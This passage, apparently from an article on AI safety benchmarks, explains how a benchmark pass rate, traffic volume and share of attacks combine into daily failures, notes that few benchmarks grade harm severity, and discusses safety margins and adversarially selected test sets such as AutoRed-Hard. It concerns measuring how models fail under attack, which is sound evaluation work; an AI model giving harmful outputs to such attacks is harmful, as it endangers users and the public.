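where N is the number of requests a product receives, h is the share of them that are attacks like those in the test, and f is the failure rate. A product with ten million requests a day and an h of one in 10,000 receives 1,000 attacks. At a pass rate of 98%, it fails 20 times a day. Another product with the same traffic and pass rate but ten times as many attacks fails 200 times a day. Yu and colleagues likewise calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in risk. In practice h is hard to estimate, even from logged conversations.

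A pass rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Twenty mildly offensive replies and twenty usable weapon designs would produce the same rate. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues also suggest borrowing the safety margins that engineers use, multiplying an estimated risk by some factor to allow for what the tests did not cover. They would treat a benchmark's failure rate as the minimum to expect in use. That is sensible for a test made of plain requests or old attacks, but other tests can give a rate that is too high. GPT-4o's 82% failure rate on AutoRed-Hard, whose prompts were selected for their difficulty, is far higher than one would expect with ordinary users, and so is a rate that comes mostly from false alarms. Before applying a margin, a developer has to know whether the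 test is likely to overstate or understate failures.
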